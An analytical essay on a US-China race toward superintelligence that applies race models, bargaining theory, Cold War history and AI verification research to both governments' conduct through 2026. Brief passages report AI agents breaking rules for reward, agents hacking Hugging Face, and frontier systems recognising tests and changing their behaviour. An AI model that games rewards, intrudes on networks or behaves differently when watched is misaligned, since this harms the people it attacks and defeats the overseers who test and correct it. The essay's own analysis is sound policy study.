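| Military value of ASI | It races for a prize that does not exist | It stays out and may be left defenceless | It funds some research and watches what others do |
| Danger of losing control | It gives up benefits it could safely have had | It races when it should stop | It may treat the lack of proof as proof of safety |
| Rival's progress | It cuts corners to catch a rival that is not ahead | It relaxes, and may be surprised | It may plan for the worst case |
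| Rival's hostility | It arms against a state that would have held back | It offers restraint that the rival exploits | It can test the rival with small concessions, or arm in case |

Nobody can supply reliable information about the technology yet. Contributors to the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues disagreed widely about when AGI would arrive, partly because they defined it differently. Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Karl Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe thought it could come within five to ten years, and Sarah Kreps allowed fifteen to thirty. Experts are also divided about the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even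 chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Espionage is little help with such questions because, although a spy can steal a rival's plans, the rival does not know whether people could control an ASI either.

Ignorance of the technology does not always encourage a race. Roussel and colleagues' model includes uncertainty about whether ASI is possible, which leaves even a strong leader unsure of victory. A leader certain of winning might be more willing to race.

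AI progress is hard to judge because AI can't be counted as easily as aircraft or missiles. Rendall and his co-authors add that tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments can reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

Motives are even harder to know, because the same conduct can serve different aims. Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower" and let Americans reach AGI first, because it expects to make better use of the technology. It would then have little reason to attack American projects but strong reason to spy on them. American officials who discovered the spying could easily mistake it for an attempt to win the race.

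### Believing in the prize but not in the danger

A government's beliefs about the value and the danger of ASI combine in four ways.

| | Thinks people would probably lose control | Thinks control would be easy |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinks ASI would be decisive** | Fears its own ASI as well as its rival's, and would prefer that nobody built one | Has reason to race and no reason to stop |
| **Thinks ASI would not be decisive** | Has reason to leave ASI alone and to want others to do the same | Builds AI mainly for profit, with no military reason to hurry |

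A government that believes in the prize but not the danger is the hardest to restrain. In the previous section's example, a security seeker that saw a 30 per cent risk of disaster preferred mutual restraint, worth 10, to racing alone, worth 7. If it sees no risk, racing alone is also worth 10. It then loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back and gains by racing if its rival races, so even slight doubt about the rival is enough to make it race. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma therefore requires both governments to see the danger. If only one does, the other will race regardless, and the first can prevent the race only by persuading the other of the danger.

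Evidence of AI's power is easier to find than evidence of its danger. Companies advertise what their systems can do, while a dangerous fault may stay hidden until something goes wrong. Some evidence of danger is now public. Rendall and his co-authors give an example of systems knowingly breaking rules in pursuit of reward, citing reports by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR on an August 2026 investigation into AI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A sceptical official can still reply that engineers will fix such faults before ASI arrives. Officials may also draw the wrong lesson from a demonstration, since a system that escapes its controls and breaks into foreign networks looks useful as a weapon as well as dangerous.

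### How knowing a rival's strength can raise the danger

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published as a journal article in 2016, found that a race can be more dangerous when each side knows how the other is doing.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Here *e* stands for enmity, and when it is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high *µ* means skill matters more than recklessness in deciding who wins.

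Suppose two teams compete and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning rather than losing brings an expected gain of *se*, so the extra chance is worth *seε*/*µ*. The reduction also brings an expected loss of *ε*/2, because the team wins half the time and its AI is then more likely to fail. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *µ*/(2*e*). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose full safety.

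If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*), again up to a maximum of 1. A strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway, while a weak team takes more risk.

If both capabilities are public, the size of the lead determines how careful the leader can be. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the laggard could win by choosing slightly less than 0.6, with almost a 60 per cent chance of success. The leader's victory would be worth nothing to the laggard, so the leader has to reduce its own safety until the laggard gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader's safety level is *s*, its lead is Δ and enmity is *e*, the laggard gets about *s* − Δ by overtaking and *s*(1 − *e*) by letting the leader win. These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*. In this example the leader settles at 0.2, which means an 80 per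 cent chance of disaster.

The formulas give the following risks of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity, *e* | Importance of skill, *µ* | Neither capability known | Each knows its own | Both capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When each team knows only its own strength, a disaster is likely only if the winner is weak, which means both teams must be weak. When strengths are public, a disaster is likely whenever the teams are close in strength. As *µ* grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close. With enmity at 1, raising *µ* from 2 to 4 cuts the risk to a quarter if strengths are private, but only to a little over half if they are public.

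Openness is safer than secrecy in the row with *e* at 0.5 and *µ* at 1. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions, so their summary, that danger increases as teams know more, is too sweeping. Total ignorance is always at least as safe as the alternatives, but a team can rarely choose not to know its own strength. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this state of ignorance, since organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

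### Adding luck

In this model the state with the highest score always wins, so even a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the model but lets luck affect the result. If one state's score exceeds its rival's by *g*, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*mg*)), where *m* is the race's decisiveness. Suppose two states are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1. If *m* is 20, that state's chance of winning rises from 50 to 88 per cent. If *m* is 2, it rises only to 55 per cent, so the state has much less reason to cut safety.

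Their results depend on this number:

- States that know nobody's strength always face at least as little risk as states that know only their own.
- More decisive races are usually more dangerous, whatever states know.
- Making both sides' strengths public raises the risk in highly decisive races but lowers it in less decisive ones. In one example, the more dangerous condition changes at an *m* of about 6.

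The disagreement with Armstrong and colleagues comes from how much a small advantage matters. They argue that public information is dangerous because it reveals close races, in which both sides cut corners. But if luck plays a large part, cutting corners brings little advantage, so two states that know they are evenly matched can both become more careful. States that know only their own strength make less of this change, because a weak state cannot tell whether its rival is much stronger and so keeps cutting corners. Public information would show some weak states that they have no realistic chance of winning, and they could then stop.

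Even in a race with no luck, making strengths public may matter little. With the values from Emery-Xu and colleagues' example, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49 per cent whether strengths are public or private.

How decisive a race is probably changes as research advances. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much a given effort would help. By 1942 scientists could forecast the remaining work much better, and the United States spent far more to finish quickly. If AI follows this pattern, openness about progress would be most useful early and most dangerous near the end. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that unfounded excitement about rapid, certain progress can add to the risk, because states act on how decisive they believe the race is.

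*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind makes development less safe, as the model predicts for states that think they are weak. In both theoretical models, however, the states have already entered the race and cannot agree to stop, so information can affect only how they race. A defensive realist would also want to know whether information could help states avoid racing.

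*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competitors that can stop, though they are firms rather than states. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm would stop if and only if its rivals did. If the firms cannot monitor one another well, the result is a war of attrition, in which each carries on hoping the others will give up first. Knowing that a rival is close behind may therefore encourage a state to cut corners, while knowing that the rival has stopped may allow it to stop too. A government could reasonably want to reveal that it has stopped and conceal how close it is to its rivals, but inspectors who confirmed that its project had stopped would probably also learn how far it had got.

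### Why rational states still fight

Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational states ever fight when a bargain would spare both the losses of war. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. A expects 50 from war and B expects 30, so both would do better with any division that gives A between 50 and 70.

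One obstacle is that states hide information. Suppose A has secretly found a flaw in B's command network that raises A's chance of victory to 85 per cent. A now expects 75 from war, but B still believes the old figure and will not concede more than 70. A could claim to have a secret advantage, but B could not tell whether A was bluffing. If A proved its claim by revealing the flaw, B would repair it. AI makes this problem worse if states can enter each other's networks unnoticed, since both may then go to war expecting to win.

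The other obstacle remains even if nobody hides anything. Suppose both sides know that A's chance of winning is 60 per cent today but will fall to 10 per cent next year, when B finishes its ASI. Next year B will have no reason to give A more than 20. It can promise A 55 today, but nothing will make it keep the promise. A therefore does better to fight now and expect 50. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. Better intelligence does not solve it and may make it worse, because A fights precisely because it knows what is coming. (Fearon also considered disputes over things that states cannot divide, but thought that side payments could usually settle them.)

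Mueller argues that major wars owe a lot to poor decisions by clever leaders who had reasonably good information.

### The German bomb

Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Germany had excellent physicists and apparently a head start, so it was reasonable to fear a German atomic bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that such a weapon might be possible. The American effort became the Manhattan Project, which by 1944 was costing 0.4 per cent of national income.

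The Germans were far behind. By the middle of 1942, German authorities had concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and they kept only a modest research programme. The Allies overestimated German progress, which made any delay seem very dangerous, including delay to check whether a nuclear test was safe.

Good evidence finally arrived in November 1944, when an American intelligence mission found German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. The papers indicated that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards because its original purpose had gone, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb on 16 July.

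Better intelligence about Germany therefore removed the fear that had started the Manhattan Project, but the project continued. By then the US government had spent most of the money and had other uses for the bomb, first against Japan and then in its relations with the Soviet Union. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. For ASI, this suggests that correcting a false belief about a rival would do the most good before governments have invested heavily and found other reasons to continue.

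Secrecy did not keep other states ignorant either. American physicists had largely stopped publishing their work on fission, and in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed this and urged Stalin to start a bomb programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or two.

### The missile gap

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed as an intercontinental missile. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". In 1958 American intelligence officially estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The Air Force feared even faster progress, and John F. Kennedy made the supposed missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

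Khrushchev was bluffing. American spy planes had found little sign of a large missile force, but they had photographed only part of the country. Satellite photographs, which began to arrive in August 1960, covered much more. A September 1961 estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. Even that was too high. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the count that year at 4 Soviet missiles and 40 American ones.

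The new information ended the belief in a Soviet lead and made American officials more confident during the Berlin crisis, but the United States kept building missiles. It had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965, partly because Kennedy had already enlarged the programme. A government that wanted only to match its rival would have found it hard to justify so many.

The correction also gave Soviet leaders more reason to fear the United States. In October 1961 an American official publicly described the country's nuclear superiority, and Soviet leaders learned that their bluff had failed. Many historians count Soviet weakness in long-range missiles among the reasons Khrushchev sent shorter-range ones to Cuba the following year. The Cuban missile crisis, the worst nuclear crisis of the Cold War, came after the United States had corrected its largest error about Soviet strength.

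Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap to show that a state may take risks if it wrongly thinks it is behind. They suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing its capabilities. But they use Sputnik to show that public information can start a race between close rivals. Sputnik's launch supports both lessons because the rocket that carried the satellite was also meant to carry the warheads. It is hard to know in advance whether a disclosure will prevent a race or start one.

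### Players with partial information

Simulation games are another source of evidence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports findings from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, in which players act as the American and Chinese governments and leading technology companies. The games took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and totaled nearly 200 hours of play.

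Players seldom accepted not knowing what their rivals were doing. They spied widely in most games, and the theft of trained models or research secrets was among the most common events. Such theft may help explain why teams often reached transformative AI at the same time. Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it less attention internally. Even after agreeing to slow down, players often deceived each other and found trust difficult. Losing players also often turned to force.

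The facilitators came to think that agreements protecting each state's autonomy were often necessary for a good outcome. This fits the earlier finding that a laggard takes fewer risks if it expects that losing would be bearable. Under such an agreement, players who believed the guarantee could reveal how much they had stolen or built without expecting to lose their independence.

These are the recollections of three senior facilitators, not a controlled experiment. The designers built the game around a race and wanted it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so it cannot show how likely a race is. The games also ended before the advances of 2025 and 2026. The games are better evidence of what people try once a race has begun, especially how readily they cheat when nobody can check.

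### What inspectors would have to see

Inspections meant to solve this problem can make the inspected state less safe. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that it helps an attacker, and that sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions. They find this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, great-power arming between the world wars, and the Cold War, which together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

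Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) explains the "dead zone" for arms control described earlier. Inspectors need to see more when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and they could do more harm with what they see when it is deeply integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Cooperation is possible if a technology avoids at least one of these problems, as many warships do because they are easy to recognise, but AI has both.

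When forbidden AI projects are hard to tell apart from permitted ones, inspections become intrusive. Suppose a country has 200 large data centres and one of them hosts a forbidden ASI project. Outside observers, using signs such as electricity consumption, would detect a forbidden project 90 per cent of the time but wrongly flag 5 per cent of ordinary sites. They could expect about ten false alarms, so a flagged site would have only about an 8 per cent chance of hosting the project. If inspectors could examine code and records and reduce false alarms to one in a thousand ordinary sites, that chance would rise to about 82 per cent. But they would also see the commercial and military secrets of many innocent sites.

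Katzke and Futerman's case for mutual restraint is strongest if an ASI project would be easy to distinguish and watch. Recent work on verification only partly supports this claim. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues studied rules for AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips. They identified six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. Using several methods together could catch violations that one missed, and some methods might confirm how a chip was used without exposing everything it had processed. But many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested against a serious attempt to defeat them.

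Vaynman and Volpe expect major AI advances to be fairly visible, because companies lead the field and have strong reasons to publicise their success. They add that this visible commercial activity could hide military work. Counting large data centres would also no longer be enough for monitoring if people could eventually build ASI on ordinary hardware, as Rendall and his co-authors expect. Rendall and his co-authors leave open whether states would accept the monitoring that an agreement required.

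A crash programme would leave many traces, but observers would find it much harder to notice when a company's ordinary research began to produce ASI. States could therefore verify a limit on computing power more easily than a promise not to build ASI, but a limit low enough to prevent ASI might also restrict AI that they wanted for their economies.

### Would faster development bring clarity?

Kreps considers the period of uncertainty before AGI the main danger, and she argues for speed because it would shorten it. She cites the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the superpowers contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

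The forecasts she expects from AGI might cover the economic effects of sanctions or how a rival would likely interpret a blockade. Governments and companies could build separate simulation systems but agree on how to test them and present their results, so that rivals at least started from similar forecasts. None would have to reveal its secrets. In the meantime, she suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring energy use to make progress visible.

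Kreps recognises that transparency can be a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that does not. She proposes that states proceed in small, verifiable steps. She also admits that AGI could make mistakes and that leaders could compound them by trusting it too much.

The difficulty of measuring AI is a more serious problem for her argument. Chips and electricity show how much computing a country can do, but they are a much weaker guide to what its best system has learned. Standard tests may not reveal this either. Rendall and his co-authors note that frontier systems can often tell when people are testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. If measurement does not improve as quickly as the systems do, faster development will leave governments more confused about what those systems can do.

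A shorter period of uncertainty is not necessarily safer. Suppose a slow approach takes ten years and carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster each year, while a fast one takes three years at 5 per cent. The total risk is about 10 per cent for the slow approach and 14 per cent for the fast one. Kreps would need to show that speed does not raise the annual risk enough to outweigh the shorter duration. Brundage's evidence that companies already cut corners under pressure suggests that it might.

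If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, openness is least helpful when a race is close and nearly decided. A fast, transparent race between the United States and China could reach that stage with each side able to see the other's progress. Kreps's proposals would be safer if governments adopted them earlier, while luck still mattered and neither side expected to win soon.

Her argument is most convincing for crises that arise from misunderstanding and weaker for those that arise from commitment problems. An accurate forecast that an American ASI would make China's deterrent useless within a year would correct any Chinese misunderstanding, but it would also give China's leaders a reason to act before the year was over.

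## What American and Chinese conduct shows

By December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had said and done enough about AI for us to compare their conduct with the theories. American conduct is the better test, because the United States leads and could choose to stop. Speeches are the weakest evidence, because governments use them to please voters and investors as well as to state their aims. Budgets, export rules and agreements are stronger evidence because they require governments to give something up, and they often don't match the speeches.

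### What Washington says

The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. It opens by placing the United States in "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Read literally, this is a hegemonic aim, since a state that only wanted security would not need dominance.

Most of the plan's recommendations are about business, though. It calls for less regulation, faster permits for data centres and power lines, and more sales of American AI abroad. It also encourages companies to release open-weight models, which anyone, including the Chinese army, can download and run. A government that meant to keep a decisive military advantage would be unlikely to recommend this. The plan also doesn't propose a state programme to build AGI, as the congressional commission had wanted. In November 2025 President Trump signed an order that compared a new programme,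 the Genesis Mission, with the Manhattan Project, but the programme's purpose is to give scientists better AI tools. Profit and prestige explain these documents at least as well as fear of China does.

Trump's language became blunter in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States would stay ahead of China and everyone else. Later that month, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

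On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, external auditors and board committees (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so the companies remain largely responsible for restraining themselves.

Offensive realism predicts that the leading state will refuse to slow down, while defensive realism would predict an offer to slow down if China did the same and inspectors could check. The September statements contain no such offer. But a president who thinks ASI would be easy to control has no reason to make one, whatever he wants from the technology. The approaching election and the AI industry's importance to the economy may also have discouraged an offer. The statements are therefore evidence against the view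 that the government fears the race itself, but they don't show that it wants to dominate China.

### What the money shows

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together put roughly $400 billion into capital investment in 2025, much of it in data centres. That is about 1.3 per cent of American output, or three times the share of national income that the Manhattan Project took in 1944. The comparison is rough, because some of the data centres are abroad and many run ordinary online services. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts with four leading AI developers worth up to $200 million each, which in total is at most one five-hundredth of what the four large companies invested that year.

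Investors' hope for profit explains the American effort better than fear of a Chinese ASI does. If that fear were driving the effort, we would expect the government to pay for much more of it. None of the realist theories predicted that companies would spend on this scale, since they assume that the state decides how hard to compete.

Chinese spending is smaller. In February 2025 Alibaba, a technology company that develops some of China's leading models, said it would invest 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) in AI and cloud computing over three years, about an eighth of what the four American companies spent in a single year. The Chinese state put 344 billion yuan into its third national chip fund in 2024. These figures are weak evidence that China is not racing, because Chinese companies cannot buy all the chips they want.

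### One export control, two readings

The United States barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had explained that the country was once content to stay a couple of generations ahead in such technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". This is hard to reconcile with defensive realism, which predicts that a secure leader will stop extending its lead. Sullivan's defenders can answer that he did not think the lead was secure, and that the official aim was to keep American chips out of Chinese weapons programmes.

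The Trump administration has both loosened and tightened limits on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and in July it let sales resume. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the American government. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the new rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

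Each part of this policy has a defensive reading and a dominance reading.

| What the United States did | As defence | As a bid for dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Banned sales of its best chips | Stops a rival's army from using American technology | Keeps China behind for good |
| Allowed sales of older chips | Leaves China enough for its economy, so that it has less to fear | Keeps Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers |
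| Restricted data centres in other countries | Closes a gap in an existing limit | Lets Washington decide what neutral countries may sell |
| Exempted American companies | Washington can supervise its own companies more easily | American companies gain an advantage in those markets |

In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States wanted to sell enough chips for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". His remark suggests that the sales may be a way to stay ahead, even though they look like a concession. A defensive realist could reply that a China dependent on American chips would also be less dangerous, so the remark does not settle whether the motive was safety or dominance.

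Better evidence for the defensive reading would be the United States relaxing its controls after China did something reassuring, such as accepting inspections. So far, policy has changed after other events. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* notes that Washington unveiled the November rule after the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections, which had strengthened calls for a harder line. Trump had earlier put off tougher limits, and when reporters asked about divisions in his administration, he answered that nobody should insult China just before a visit. He has also suggested selling China Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best, which would be close to the policy Sullivan abandoned.

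Defensive realism predicts that a state's effort will follow its beliefs about attack and defence, but American export policy seems to follow elections, summits and Nvidia's sales at least as closely. Offensive realism does no better, since a state determined to gain as much power as possible would not have licensed the H200. The theory that interest groups shape policy explains the reversals best, although it would have been hard to predict from it which group would win in a given month.

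Chinese officials also describe their own measures as defensive. World Journal's *美政府示警投資風險 北京：惡意干涉中國內政* reports that on 1 December 2026 China's commerce ministry accused the United States of using its chip and computing rules to suppress Chinese AI. The ministry said China's new laws, which had prompted an American warning to investors, were defensive and aimed at no particular country. Both governments may believe what they say, as in the naval rivalry that Jervis describes, but a government with larger ambitions would also call its measures defensive.

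China's response to the November rule is more informative. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. Strict enforcement could therefore remove about two fifths of that computing power. A government convinced that the next few years of computing would decide its survival would treat this as an emergency. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended a suspension of its own curbs on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals the United States needs for chips and military equipment. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said that China was showing "some patience" and had many options for later.

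Defensive realism predicts such restraint from a state that feels reasonably secure. The restraint also suits Xi domestically, because he wants stable relations with Washington before a party congress in 2027. A patient hegemon might behave the same way while building up its own chip industry. The restraint fits badly only with the idea that Beijing thinks it is in the last stage of a race for ASI.

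### What Chinese plans aim for

China's 2017 AI plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and American advocates of racing often cite this ambition to lead. More recent plans are mainly about using AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for an "AI Plus" initiative to spread the technology through industry, science, public services and daily life. The guidelines call for more than 70 per cent of the relevant sectors to use new AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. These targets measure how widely AI is used rather than how capable the best system is.

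China's plans make sense for a state that expects AI to spread gradually and to benefit most the states that apply it best. Defensive realism is compatible with these plans because a richer China is harder to coerce. Offensive realism is too, since Mearsheimer counts wealth as a basis of military power. Both explanations fit less well if Chinese leaders expect ASI within a few years, because AI in hospitals and factories would do little to protect a country whose rival had gained a decisive advantage.

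Beijing also wants to make its own chips, and has accepted some delay to do so. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying several Nvidia products during 2025. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that in November 2026 the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was placing few orders for the H200 while it tried to build its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind. A government in a hurry to build ASI would presumably take every good chip it could get. Beijing seems to care more about not depending on a supplier that could cut it off.

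A state's search for independence can look much more like a race when seen from outside. Reuters reported in *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West in AI chips* (2025) that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the machine needed to print the most advanced circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML sells such machines, and export controls keep them out of China. The team included former ASML engineers. The prototype had not yet produced working chips. The government's target was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

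American controls gave China a strong security reason to start such a project, and the project gives Americans a reason to fear that the controls are failing. This is the clearest case of a security dilemma in the AI competition so far. Ambition could also explain the project, because a country that hoped to dominate would need the same machine.

China's proposals for global AI governance are just as hard to interpret. In July 2025 it published an action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, and Xi has urged the United Nations to take a leading role. A security seeker would favour international rules, but so would a trailing state that wanted to restrain the leader and win friends among poorer countries. The proposals would be stronger evidence that China seeks security if they included limits that China itself would find hard to accept.

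### Is China racing to ASI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks it is not. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and his co-authors reached a similar view in October 2026. They write that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to ASI. They also see much less secrecy and control of technology than there was in the nuclear arms race. Many Chinese companies publish their best models for anyone to download, which would be odd in a country that wanted to keep a decisive weapon to itself. (It is less odd for companies that are behind and want customers.)

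There is evidence on the other side, and it has grown since 2024.

- In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, called for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence". The Chinese phrase can mean AGI, but it can also mean AI with many uses.
- DeepSeek, whose models surprised American investors in early 2025, has named AGI as its goal. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, said that AGI was only a beginning and that the ultimate aim was ASI. NBC News discussed his speech in *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), which Rendall and his co-authors cite as a contrasting view.
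- William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University argued in *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025) that China is also trying another route to AGI, in which AI systems learn by working throughout a city's economy. If they are right, a policy of applying AI widely may be part of a search for AGI instead of an alternative to it.
- In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States. This suggests more concern for secrecy than the openness of Chinese models would lead us to expect.
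- The American Treasury has imposed sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups for allegedly stealing trade secrets. The Chinese commerce ministry says the accusation has no factual basis.

The company statements show that some of the people building Chinese AI want ASI, or want investors to think they do, but not that the party has adopted the goal. Theft, if it happened, would be as consistent with a fast-follower strategy as with racing. The argument from Wuhan is the most serious challenge to Ó hÉigeartaigh because it would explain away the best evidence for his side. But it also makes the claim that China is racing very hard to refute, since almost any use of AI could count as progress towards AGI.

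Statements by Chinese experts in December 2026 make it harder to claim that Beijing has never considered the possibility of a sudden lead in AI. At a forum in Hong Kong, they discussed the main reason for expecting one, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. The moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, said the process was no longer only theoretical and had already begun in the industry, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. People who advise the Chinese government therefore know about this possible route to a sudden lead.

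Most plausibly, the Chinese state wants to avoid being left behind or cut off, and some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI with its approval. A secret state project remains possible, but it would need a great many chips, and a government planning one would take a large risk by letting so much of the country's advanced computing take place in foreign data centres within reach of American rules. The state's aims could also change quickly if its leaders come to believe the American story about a race.

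### China's refusal to slow down

The Chinese foreign ministry responded briefly to the American executives' calls for a slowdown in September 2026. The ministry saw no reason for a pause and promised to continue the open and inclusive development of AI, as Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Правительство Китая отвергло призывы миллиардеров из технологической отрасли к замедлению развития ИИ*. At the Hong Kong forum, Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory and sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, the head of another research institute, thought evidence and the market should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* relays their remarks from the South China Morning Post.

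Neither defensive nor offensive realism predicts that a trailing state will readily agree to a general slowdown, because a slowdown would preserve the leader's advantage. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of a desire to dominate. It may also reflect a different view of the danger, since Gong described AI as a system built by engineers rather than an uncontrollable natural force.

Gao's position leaves more room for an agreement than his slogan suggests. He said restrictions should target systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Both proposals cover the kind of system most likely to lead to a loss of control, and neither would stop a country from using AI in its economy. Katzke and Futerman's case for restraint requires only an agreement not to build ASI, so a deal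 that Gao and Amodei could both support might be enough, if anyone could verify it.

### A dialogue with two names

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and they met again in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the second meeting was the first AI dialogue held within the two countries' trade consultations. Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. After Xi's state visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but each government described these arrangements differently. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

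| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Incident channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Despite its American name, the dialogue is not specifically about ASI. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use his term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference would matter if an ordinary AI system accidentally broke into a foreign network, because officials would have to decide whether that counted as an "SI incident".

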